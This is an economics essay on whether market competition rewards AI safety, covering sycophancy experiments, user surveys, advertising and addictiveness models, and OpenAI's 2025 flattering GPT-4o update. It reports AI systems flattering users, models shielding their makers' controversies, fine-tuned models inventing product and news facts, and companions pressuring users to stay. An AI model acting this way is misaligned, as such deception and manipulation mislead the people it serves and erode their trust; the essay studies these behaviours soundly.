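Some protections matter only in an emergency. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in 150 conversations each. Researchers opened each conversation by disclosing suicidal thoughts, then counted how many times they had to decline outside help before the chatbot stopped recommending it. The results varied widely, and companies' flagship models were at both ends of the range, so a user could not have guessed the result from how advanced a model was. All four Claude models were among those that stopped soonest, which might surprise people who choose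 Claude because they think of Anthropic as cautious. Knowing an older version would not always have helped either, since OpenAI's models changed a great deal from one version to the next.

More persistence may not always be better, because someone in distress could tire of hearing the same advice and close the app. But people choosing an assistant know nothing about this, and most do not expect to need such advice.

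### Do people want to be flattered?

Experiments on sycophancy have reached seemingly contradictory conclusions. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people described a quarrel from their own lives to an assistant and discussed it for eight rounds. The researchers had told the assistant to treat the person's conduct either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. People who got the agreeable version rated its answers 9 percent higher, trusted it 8 to 9 percent more and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again. Another 804 people, who read about other people's quarrels and one reply from an assistant, showed much the same preferences.

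Participants described the agreeable assistant as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so they evidently enjoyed the agreement without recognizing the bias. They also became 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. Protection against sycophancy therefore also has some outside benefit (e), because the people who would have received those apologies are not users of the assistant.

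In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 participants each discuss a personal situation in short conversations with three unlabeled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic one, and at most about a quarter picked each of the others. Those who picked the sycophantic assistant tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

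The same researchers also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned assistant every other day. Those with the sycophantic assistant kept finding it more helpful than others found the neutral one, and they felt better understood as the weeks passed. This suggests that sycophancy is not an experience quality, since a dozen conversations might otherwise have taught people to discount it. The sycophantic group also ended up slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral group did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and few people would think to attribute that difference to an assistant.

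Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found the opposite preference. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing savings and estimating a tax bill. Most of the decisions carried a bonus or real consequences. Before some decisions, participants talked for about three minutes with an ordinary assistant, and before others with one that had an extra instruction to help them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards.

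Of the points the ordinary assistant raised, 62 percent supported the user's first inclination. The extra instruction increased that to 77 percent. Participants rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. Asked whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, and knowing that their answer might count, about 65 percent said yes. The extra sycophancy lowered this share by 1.5 percentage points, a difference barely distinguishable from chance.

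These effects are small. In the same experiment, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised demand by 5.6 points, almost four times as much, although participants did not know which model they had. A provider that wants to attract users would gain much more from improving its model than from adjusting how much the model flatters them.

### Why the experiments disagree

Placing all these assistants on a single scale from harsh to fawning resolves much of the conflict. The critical assistant in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment is at the harsh end. It was instructed to condemn whatever the user had done, and no company sells anything like it. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral assistant is somewhere in the middle. Today's commercial assistants are closer to the fawning end. Cheng and colleagues checked that their agreeable version endorsed users' conduct about as often as commercial models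 do, and Conlon and Schwardmann designed their ordinary assistant to resemble ChatGPT. Conlon and Schwardmann's extra-sycophantic version is more fawning than all of these.

People therefore preferred roughly today's level of agreement to condemnation, but showed little enthusiasm for more fawning responses. Both results make sense if most users want about as much flattery as they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this, and stress that their participants did not necessarily dislike sycophancy itself. One would also expect this match between what users want and what they get if firms follow their users' wishes.

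The result from Ibrahim and colleagues makes it harder to argue that people merely dislike being scolded, because their participants could have chosen a neutral assistant. But a second program had removed any validating language from that assistant's replies, so some participants may have rejected it for being cold. They also couldn't choose an assistant that disagreed with them kindly.

The subject of the conversation may matter too. A quarrel with a sister puts a person's self-respect at stake in a way that estimating a tax bill seldom does, and flattery about tax costs money if it leads to a wrong answer. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more eager to consult an assistant about questions with a correct answer than about moral ones, so they most wanted help with decisions where flattery is least useful. But the subject and the point of comparison both changed between the teams'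 experiments, so these results cannot show how much each contributed. An experiment that offered the same assistants for tax questions and family quarrels could isolate the effect of the subject.

None of the participants gave up anything to act on their preference. Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions, Ibrahim and colleagues did not require participants to keep using the assistant they picked, and Conlon and Schwardmann carried out the choices of only one participant in a hundred. Someone whose files and past conversations are in one service would need a stronger reason to leave it.

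There is little evidence so far that AI companies are competing to make their models more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model favored the user's inclination, but sycophancy had shown no statistically significant trend since 2024. Even if the slight upward drift were real, models would take ten years to become as sycophantic as the extra-sycophantic version. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts how many ChatGPT users called it unusable when it became too flattering in 2025. But users also protested the retirement of GPT-4o, an agreeable older model that 0.1 percent of them still opened daily, according to Fortune (2026).

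For personal advice, then, f is probably negative for a provider that makes its assistant much less flattering than today's, and close to zero for one that only stops the flattery from growing. The losses from flattery also vary with the subject. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the ordinary assistant reduced people's errors despite its bias when there was a correct answer. The more flattering version seems to have reduced errors less, while making people more certain that they were right.

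### What people say when they choose an assistant

Surveys can cover more kinds of safety than sycophancy. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked AI users in late 2025 to rate how much each of nine reasons had mattered in adopting the services they used. ChatGPT's users gave the highest score to its interface, Claude's to how well it suited their work, and DeepSeek's to recommendations from other people. For Grok, xAI's assistant, the top reason was its content policy, at 3.69 out of 5. The researchers think Grok attracts people who find other assistants too restrictive, but only 26 Grok users answered.

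Safety was not among the nine reasons, so the survey cannot show that people ignore it. An open question about the most frustrating limitation of AI assistants is more informative, because respondents could name anything. Of 170 answers, 38 complained of invented facts, 26 of refusals and other censorship, and only five of sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with the user too much. Users seem to notice inaccuracy and want less of it, so f is clearly positive for at least some improvements in accuracy. They also notice refusals and want fewer.

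Awan and colleagues are only partly right to call invented facts and censorship a direct trade-off. They reason that tighter filters reduce invented facts and increase censorship. An assistant that declines to answer when it is unsure will make fewer errors and annoy more people, but a filter that blocks a novelist's poisoning scene does not catch false citations.

The respondents came mostly from Reddit and professional networks, and four in five used AI daily, so they are more expert than the general public. More than 82 percent used at least two services, so a provider probably loses less by being strict with them than the two-firm model implies.

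### What people do after a controversy

A public dispute in early 2026 tested whether users punish a company for its conduct. Anthropic lost a contract with the US Department of Defense after refusing to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department hours later. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) notes that the department had accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those Anthropic wanted.

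*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports figures for the following days from Sensor Tower, an app analytics firm. On Saturday, February 28, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent from the day before. Claude's US downloads rose 37 percent on Friday, February 27, and 51 percent on Saturday, and they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time on March 2.

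The effect on use was much smaller. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13 percent that Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, but were then only 2 percent below the previous week. Few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so even a fourfold increase in deletions may not remove many users. ChatGPT's audience on phones was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

Claude was also growing before the dispute. It ranked 124th in Apple's US app store in late January and had climbed about a hundred places by February 22. Fortune (2026) reported in early March that free users were up more than 60 percent since the start of the year, but some of that increase must have come before the Pentagon dispute was in the news.

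ChatGPT was already losing market share before the boycott. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reports that ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market fell from 69.1 to 45.3 percent in the preceding year, or about two percentage points a month. Later Sensor Tower figures, reported by The American Bazaar, show a fall from 50 percent in January 2026 to 46 percent at the end of May. The two sets of figures measure slightly different markets, but they give no reason to think that the boycott sped up the decline. Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, also gained users.

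The dispute was more about ethics than product safety, and nobody's assistant became more or less dangerous to them that weekend. In the two-firm model, users put no value on outside safety, which protects only other people, but here some users switched assistants out of concern for the possible victims of surveillance and weapons. They could do so because the news was simple and there was an obvious alternative. If a company quietly halved its testing for cyberattacks, users would have no such news to react to. The users who switched also seem to have responded more to Anthropic's public stand than to the terms of the contracts, if the two companies' limits were as similar as Axios reports.

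### Paying for safety

Researchers could measure f directly through willingness to pay. They could describe a safer assistant as an app store would and ask people how much more they would pay for it, then explain what the protection does and ask again. The first amount divided by the second is f. If people offer $3 before the explanation and $10 after it, f is 0.3. People tend to exaggerate when they don't actually have to pay, but the ratio doesn't change if they exaggerate by the same proportion both times.

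The evidence from actual spending is less direct. Claude's US revenue from in-app subscriptions rose 28 percent on the Friday of the Pentagon dispute and 25 percent on the Saturday, so some newcomers paid for Claude rather than just downloading the free app in protest. But Lee notes that Claude had recently added a feature for importing memories from other assistants, which would have given people a practical reason to switch.

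Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent, or $5 a month on a $20 plan. In response, 43.5 percent said they would keep their plan, about 20 percent would move to a competitor, 14.5 percent would give up AI tools, and the rest would take a cheaper plan. A provider that raised its price by $5 to fund safety work could expect similar losses, except among customers who could see the added safety and wanted it.

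### Rough values for f

No single value of f fits all of this evidence. The table gives likely values for several improvements. These are judgments based on the evidence above, because none of the studies measured f.

| Improvement | When users find out | Likely f |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors in work that users can check | Soon after use | Well above zero |
| Fewer errors in advice they cannot check | Seldom | A little above zero |
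| Much less flattery in personal advice | The tone at once, the bias seldom | Negative |
| No increase in flattery from today's level | The tone at once, the bias seldom | About zero, perhaps slightly positive |
| Stricter refusals that also protect users | At the first refusal | Negative for those refused, otherwise about zero |
| More persistence with a suicidal user | Only in a crisis | About zero |

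Tests for dangerous misuse are not in the table, because f is undefined for a protection that benefits only outsiders.

In the earlier example, where the price was stuck at zero and m was twice t, f had to be one half for firms to supply the level of safety that is best for users alone. Accuracy in work that users can check might plausibly reach that value, but the other rows fall well short.

### Ratings, audits and safety indexes

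If the trouble is that users cannot see a protection, someone else can inspect it and publish the result. Zhang and colleagues model this with two competing firms, one of which can build a more reliable assistant and pay for an honest certificate. The reliable assistant is worth v dollars more to each user, but it is slower, which costs them ℓ dollars. Everyone notices the delay, while only a fraction of users, λ, understand the certificate. On average, users therefore perceive an advantage of

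λv − ℓ

although the true advantage is v − ℓ. In the terms of the two-firm model,

f = (λv − ℓ)/(v − ℓ)

Suppose the reliability is worth $10 a year and the delay costs $2. If one user in ten understands the certificate, the average user sees a disadvantage of $1, and f is −1/8. The more reliable assistant loses users, even though it would make each of them $8 better off. If six in ten understand it, the average user sees an advantage of $4, and f rises to 1/2. A better certificate can turn f from negative to positive without changing the assistant or anyone's tastes.

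Zhang and colleagues show that when too few users understand the certificate, the market can fall into what they call a quality trap, in which both firms offer the less reliable assistant even though people would be better off overall if one of them offered the reliable version. This can happen even though nobody in the model lies and the certificate is always accurate, because a firm offering the reliable version cannot win enough users to recover its costs.

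Their firms also set prices, which makes a certificate less profitable than it would be for a free service, because the rival responds by cutting its own price by a third of the advantage that users perceive. For a small advantage that adds nothing to the cost of serving users, the certified firm gains about 33 cents of profit, averaged over all users in the market, for each dollar of perceived advantage. If the price is stuck at zero, the rival cannot cut it. With m at $20 and t at $10, a perceived advantage of a dollar wins 5 percent of the market, which adds a full dollar of profit on the same average. The price floor therefore strengthens the incentive to prove that an assistant is safe, provided that users can understand the proof.

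Most people will not read a technical audit, so they need its results in a simpler form. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a safety index that gives AI companies letter grades. A grade is easy to understand, but it combines protection for users with protection for everyone else, so someone who cares only about bad medical advice cannot tell how much of a company's B reflects that risk. An employer choosing an assistant for 10,000 staff could make more use of the detail in an audit, because it can pay someone to read it.

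It is less certain that information would change what users want. Cheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people may turn against flattery once someone points it out, as they do with a friend whose praise proves insincere. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants which drawbacks of AI concerned them. Those who named sycophancy or flattery responded to the ordinary assistant's advice much as everyone else did, so general awareness of the problem seems to make little difference. A label on a particular answer, or a comparison with an impartial reply, might have more effect.

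Ratings can also work against safety where f is negative because of users' tastes. A published ranking of how often assistants refuse would help the parent of a twelve-year-old find a strict one, but it could also help other users find one that refuses almost nothing. A provider that competes on its grade has a reason to neglect whatever the grade leaves out, much as English hospitals seem to have neglected unmeasured care in the 1990s.

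Users increasingly get their news from assistants, which gives providers some influence over what users hear about the providers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) used 206 negative news stories to test whether 21 models from seven companies treated their own makers' controversies more gently than other companies'. Some did, and the paper gives examples from Grok, DeepSeek, Claude and GPT-5.5. In one example, the reply advised against boycotting OpenAI or materially reducing use of its products. The researchers found no such favoritism in the models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. An assistant that plays down its maker's failures lowers f for the users who rely on it most, because they are the least likely to hear about those failures elsewhere.

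## Payment in attention: advertising, time spent and safety

In the two-firm model, each user brings a provider the same m dollars a year, however much they use the assistant. This roughly describes a flat subscription, but advertising revenue rises with use, because someone who talks to an assistant for an hour a day sees more advertisements than someone who asks it one question a week. A provider that sells advertisements therefore gains from longer use as well as from more users, and some kinds of safety shorten use.

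### Revenue from users and revenue from hours

An assistant that tells a distressed person at two in the morning to ring a friend gives up the advertising it could have shown for the rest of the night. Let k be the revenue that a provider loses from each existing user, through shorter use, for every dollar's worth of safety it adds. Suppose also that advertisers spend the money elsewhere, so that the provider's loss is no loss to society. The ratio of the safety that competition produces to the best level then becomes

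s∗/s° = (mf/t − k)/(1 + e)

In the earlier market of 100 users, with m at $20, t at $10, f at 0.3 and no benefit to outsiders, a safety improvement worth $1 to each user still wins a firm one and a half new users, worth $30. But if the improvement shortens use enough to cost the firm 40 cents per existing user, the firm loses $20 on its original 50. It will then pay at most $10 for an improvement worth $50 to those users, and the ratio of what it will pay to what the improvement is worth falls from 0.6 to 0.2. If the loss is 60 cents per user, it cancels the $30 gain and the firm leaves the improvement out.

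For a subscription service, k can be negative. Subscribers pay a flat fee, but every message uses computing time, so a protection that shortens conversations saves the service money as long as subscribers still renew.

Most ChatGPT advertising campaigns pay for clicks or for results such as sales, according to an OpenAI statement cited by Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) in *Monetizing Intelligence*. This rewards commercial conversations more than long ones. A five-minute conversation about running shoes may earn more than an hour-long one about a divorce, and it costs less to serve. Advertising also brings in little so far, about a dollar a year per weekly user, so a protection that halved the time people spent on ChatGPT would cost OpenAI some 50 cents per user a year.

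### How rivals can make a service harder to put down

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) shows when competition for users' time makes services worse, rather than better as is usually hoped. In the paper's model, platforms charge nothing and earn in proportion to the attention they receive. Each platform first chooses how addictive to make its service. A person then decides which platforms to join, and finally divides a limited amount of attention among them.

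Here, a service is more addictive (has a higher d) if, at any given amount of use, it is worth less to the user but one more minute on it is worth more. Habit can produce this combination. Someone who has grown used to a service needs a certain amount of it just to feel as they did before, so they get less out of the first half hour and have a stronger reason to go on. Endless scrolling and randomly timed rewards in games are often suspected of making services addictive.

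Raising d therefore makes users less willing to join, but makes those who have joined stay longer. Ichihashi and Kim assume that a user's far-sighted self decides whether to join and their short-sighted self decides when to stop. Each platform then raises d as far as it can without losing the user. With several platforms, each stops raising d when the user would be equally happy to keep using them all or to drop one and give the time to the others.

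If attention is so scarce that a person would spend all of it on a single harmless service, a monopolist gains nothing from addictiveness and sets it at zero. Two platforms both make their services more addictive to take time from each other. They still split the person's time evenly, as they would have done anyway, but both services are worse. When attention is plentiful, a monopolist raises addictiveness until the person is barely willing to join. A rival limits how far it can go, because the person can use the rival's service instead.

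The paper draws its graphs with u = 1 − e^(d − a) for the value of a service, where a is the attention the person gives it, and a cost of 0.5 per unit of attention. The same functions give these results, in arbitrary units:

| Attention available | Platforms | Addictiveness | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (scarce) | One | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 (scarce) | Two | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 (plentiful) | One | 0.31 | 0 |
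| 1.2 (plentiful) | Two | 0.21 | 0.05 |

In the scarce case, two platforms with no addictive features would give the user 0.22, so competition for time halves what the user gets.

A platform that charges a fixed fee gains nothing from an extra hour of use and can charge more for a better service, so it sets d at zero. This does not necessarily leave the user better off. In the scarce case, each of two platforms would charge about 0.07 and leave the user with 0.08, less than the 0.11 from the free, addictive versions. Free platforms have to limit how addictive they are, because the more addictive both services are, the more a user gains by dropping one and giving the time to the other. With a fee, the user loses money instead of quality. The paid version is plainly better for other people harmed by a user's dependence, such as a neglected family.

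Ichihashi and Kim also consider a curfew, a legal limit on users' total time across platforms. Under monopoly, a curfew can restore the best outcome, but when platforms compete, some addictiveness always remains because they still compete for the permitted hours. A separate limit for each platform would work better. Users will not impose the limit on themselves, since one person's restraint doesn't change how a platform designs its service. Where addictive features are expensive to develop, platforms would profit from a joint cap on them.

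It is currently doubtful whether AI assistants fit the harmful case. They meet one condition, since people use more than one assistant. More than four in five respondents in Awan and colleagues' survey used at least two AI services. If each person could join only one platform, the platforms would compete for that choice by setting d at zero. It is harder to judge whether attention is scarce, which depends on whether addictive features lengthen total use or merely move it from one service to another. The number of people using assistants is still growing quickly, which suggests that providers can gain hours of use without taking them from one another, and in that case rivalry helps. However, assistants also compete with video and social networks for people's idle time in the evening, and the total amount of that time can hardly grow.

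In the model, users' foresight limits how addictive a service can be, because people avoid a service they expect to regret using. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment kept finding a flattering assistant helpful, so they don't seem to have noticed a habit forming. If users can't foresee dependence, they will join anyway, and both a monopolist and a competing firm can make their services more addictive than the model allows.

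### What advertising can pay for

Advertising revenue can also pay for computing time, and so for better answers. Ji and colleagues study one provider with no rivals, which offers a menu of plans. Each plan has a response quality q, an advertising load α between 0 and 1, and a price. Users differ in how much they value quality, and this value, θ, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A user's benefit is

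θq(1 − δα) − price

Here δ is the fraction of quality that a full load of advertising destroys, perhaps because people trust the advice less or keep back details the assistant needs. From each user the provider earns the price plus advertising revenue of

λqα + r(α − α²/2)

The first term is unusual because it makes advertisements more valuable as answers improve, since a model that understands what somebody wants can also pick a better advertisement. The second term does not depend on quality.

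With subscriptions alone, the provider gives the less keen half of users nothing useful. It could serve many of them at a profit, but a decent cheap plan would tempt richer customers to switch down. Advertising changes the sum, because a better answer to a low-paying user now brings in λ as well. One of the paper's examples sets λ at 0.2, r at 0.15 and δ at 0.6, and its formulas then sort users as follows:

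| Users, from least to most keen | What they get | Compared with subscriptions alone |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | Advertisements and no useful service | No change |
| Next 42% | Useful service with full advertising | Better off |
| Next 18% | Lower quality and some advertising | Worse off |
| Top 15% | The same service without advertising | Worse off, because the price is higher |

More than half of the second group would have had no useful service. The top group loses because the plans just below theirs have become worse, which lets the provider charge more for the plan without advertisements.

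In this model, a limit on advertising can help or harm users. In another example, with λ at 0.5, r at 0.18 and δ at 0.9, users' total benefit is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 with a complete ban and 0.049 with a cap at 78 percent of the full load. The cap stops advertisements from spoiling the cheap plans but leaves enough revenue to pay for them. In this example, advertising does great damage and everyone gets some useful service. When a group at the bottom gets no useful service, as in the table, tightening the limit slightly from its loosest setting makes users worse off overall because it pushes more people into that group. A regulator would need to know which case applies before choosing a limit.

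In *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*, Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim (2026) reach a nearly opposite conclusion about investment. In their model, a platform chooses the quality of all its content, then decides how much of it each user may see. When advertising becomes more profitable, the platform opens more of its content to people who pay little. Better content would then make the cheap plans more tempting to subscribers, so the platform invests less in quality.

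The two results differ largely because of when the provider chooses quality. Ji and colleagues let the provider set a separate quality for each plan, as an AI company does when it gives paying users more computing time per answer. In the other economic model, quality is the same for everyone, like the training of the AI model behind all the plans. Safety involves both kinds of quality. Extra checks on a medical answer cost money every time, and advertising could pay for them. But most alignment effort goes into the shared AI model, where more advertising may weaken the incentive to invest.

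Neither paper is specifically about safety. For safety to benefit as capability does in Ji and colleagues' model, a safer answer would have to make the advertisement beside it more valuable, which the model would represent with a separate λ for safety. Accurate product advice may have this effect, but testing whether an AI model could help someone attack a power station does not.

### Losing the people who dislike advertisements

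Advertisements also drive users away. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model an assistant that decides for each question whether to include an advertisement in its answer. In the model, an advertisement earns money immediately but makes users more likely to leave for good. An answer without one earns nothing at the time, but it adds to the good experience that keeps people using the service and may lead them to subscribe.

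The provider's best policy is to show an advertisement only if the immediate revenue exceeds the future revenue it puts at risk. It should therefore avoid showing advertisements to users who are sensitive to them, or with answers that would impress users if they were ad-free. A stronger rival raises the cutoff because annoyed users can leave more easily, which puts more future revenue at risk. In a simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, always showing advertisements brought in money early but then left the provider with fewer users and subscribers. Stopping the advertisements later did not fully reverse these losses.

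Competition can reduce the advertising in an assistant and still make the assistant worse, as rivals can in *Addictive Platforms*. An advertisement in the middle of an answer makes people want to stop, so competition for attention discourages it. The same competition can reward addictive features because they make people want to continue. A market may therefore produce assistants that show few advertisements and are hard to stop using.

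Zhang, Jiao and colleagues assume that advertising drives users away and choose the strength of the effect, so their simulation cannot be used to estimate how many users leave because of it. The simulated rival is only an outside option that becomes more attractive, and it does not choose its own advertisements in response.

### Strictness and the fear of bad company

Social media companies have had to decide how much harmful material to allow for much longer than AI companies have. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, compare a platform that sells advertisements with one that charges its users. In their model, people enjoy posting, and those with more extreme views enjoy it more. They dislike reading anything more extreme than their own posts. A platform that removes extreme material therefore loses the people who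 wrote it and attracts people with milder views.

An advertising platform is more likely to moderate content than a subscription platform, because it wants as many users as possible and many users are mild. But it moderates less strictly, because a subscription platform also gains when the remaining users will pay more for a calmer service. A more accurate filter always benefits a subscription platform but may not benefit an advertising platform, since better filtering can shrink its audience. An advertising platform that moderates is more lenient than would be best for society, while a subscription platform is stricter.

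Only part of this carries over to assistants. Other users don't see the poisoning scene a novelist asks for, so a provider doesn't attract mild users by refusing to write it. The result about technology seems more relevant. A provider funded by advertising wants to keep the marginal user, so it will invest in telling harmful requests from harmless ones mainly when this lets it refuse less often, which still has some value for honest users.

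Liu and colleagues leave out advertisers' wishes, which can instead make a platform stricter. In early 2017 several large companies discovered that their advertisements were running beside extremist videos on YouTube, and many suspended their spending. YouTube, which had relied on imperfect software and reports from viewers, then wrote more explicit rules about what could earn advertising money. From February 2018, it also stopped paying channels with fewer than 1,000 subscribers or 4,000 hours of viewing. The boycott is good evidence that advertisers can have this effect within a year. In the terms used above, their fear of appearing beside such videos lowers k, because safer content earns more per hour.

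The minimum size for channels shows how crudely a platform may respond to advertisers. A small channel about gardening lost its income along with one about race war. Advertisers wanted to avoid embarrassment, and the platform could help them do so with little effort by excluding small channels, which were too numerous to check.

Some of the material also moved to Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly and the rules are looser. Andres, Rossi and Tremblay (2023), in *YouTube "Adpocalypse"*, followed more than 11,000 video makers on Patreon and compared those who also used YouTube with those who didn't, before and after December 2017. The YouTube users began to post more material for paying fans and gained subscribers. The total toxicity of that material, as scored by software from the titles, rose, though the average item was no more toxic than before. The study does not measure whether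 YouTube itself became safer. It suggests that advertisers' pressure on one service may benefit the public less than it benefits the advertisers if people can take the same content elsewhere.

An AI provider probably faces less of this pressure than YouTube did. A journalist can photograph an advertisement beside a public video, but only one user sees an advertisement beside a private conversation, and the advertiser may never learn what the assistant said. The provider can also keep advertisements away from conversations about suicide or weapons without making those conversations any safer. The remaining pressure comes from the fear of a general scandal.

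### Training a model to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tests how winning attention affects a model's honesty. Two small open-weight models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, had to sell electronic goods, write campaign statements for real candidates, and turn news articles into social media posts.

El and Zou had a model write two competing messages for each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, commented on both messages and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then tested it on 1,024 new cases, and another model, GPT-4o, checked each message against the source for false or harmful content. El and Zou had instructed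 the models to stay truthful.

The table gives results for the second version. The last column shows how many percentage points above 50 percent the trained model's share of wins was against the same model before training.

| Problem | Model | Before training | After training | Extra wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | 0.5 |
| Misrepresented products | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | 5.9 |
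| Election disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | 3.0 |
| Election disinformation | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 4.9 |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.5 |
| Disinformation in posts | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | 2.4 |

Behavior became worse in 18 of 20 comparisons when both training methods and two further measures, populist language and encouragement of unsafe behavior, are included. One trained model told shoppers that a watch case was made of silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

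The most quoted figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, is for Qwen, where it rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts, or from about 17 messages to 49. Llama's posts became more accurate under the same training. Some other changes were very small, such as Qwen's rise in misrepresented products, which was about four messages in a thousand and came with almost no gain in sales. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods.

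The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the audience members' life stories with bare facts such as age and income, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation was unchanged on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Training for approval can make a model less honest, but the size of the effect varies with the model and the audience.

Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, about the margin the simulation had predicted. This shows that the training made the messages more persuasive, but not whether buyers would have been satisfied. The simulated shopper never receives the product, so it cannot discover that the case isn't silicone. It also cannot leave a bad review or stop buying from the seller, which is how buyers in a market would punish dishonesty. El and Zou expect that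 people with outside knowledge might penalize invented facts.

The experiment is therefore most informative about markets where people choose once and seldom find out. It also covers sellers and politicians who use AI, not AI companies competing for users. The closest thing to a test of that competition happened by accident.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It was so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and reports that, besides flattering people, the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

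OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to give answers that score higher. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

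OpenAI then had several chances to notice the problem. The new version did well on automatic tests, but none of those that could stop a release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the test results over their impression, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

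OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and started restoring the old version of the model on Monday. Its *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published the next day, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to treat problems with personality and deception as possible reasons to stop a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

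Later reporting puts more weight on growth. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) date the first warnings to March, when chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders were receiving strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. That was a month before the update, so withdrawing the update cannot have removed the whole problem. According to an excerpt in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. By this account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns but lost the argument when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

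According to The Decoder's summary of the Times investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These are the cases reporters could find among hundreds of millions of users, and they don't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

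The two accounts agree on the sequence of events, but OpenAI emphasizes that a measurement failed, while the employees emphasize that the company preferred one measurement to another. Both may be right, since a firm under pressure to grow will tend to trust the measurement that is rising.

Advertising was not to blame, because ChatGPT carried no advertisements until February 2026. OpenAI was trying to attract and keep users it hoped to earn money from later, and in the two-firm model that is enough to make a firm follow users' tastes, including a taste for agreement. Return rates also measure something different from hours of use. A person who comes back each morning for two minutes raises the return rate but adds little to the hours. Advertising adds a direct payment for use that OpenAI already had reason to encourage.

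The excess flattery was obvious, users complained, and OpenAI corrected it within days. The quick correction fits experiments suggesting that people want roughly as much flattery as they get today and little more. A slower increase would not have prompted the same complaints.

### Companions and the long goodbye

Some AI services are companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner. With a companion, it is hard to tell the wish for a good conversation from the wish for a long one. Suppose a companion answers "good night" by saying it will be lonely and asking for ten more minutes. Many users would think less of it, and many of those would stay anyway. The companion would be addictive in Ichihashi and Kim's sense, because the reply makes the service worse but harder to leave.

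An A/B test would probably favor the plea. It would record longer conversations the same evening, but a user who comes to resent the pressure may not leave until months after the test has ended. A provider could avoid this error by checking whether people still use the service six months later and whether they say they are glad of it, but a small company that must show investors growth every quarter may not want to wait that long.

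Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI have studied how emotional use of a general assistant affects people. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* describes two studies. In one, 4,076 volunteers let the researchers study their ChatGPT conversations, over 4 million in all, and answered questions about how the conversations made them feel. For the other, the researchers recruited 981 people. MIT Media Lab reports that the model's behavior and the user's behavior both influence social and emotional outcomes.

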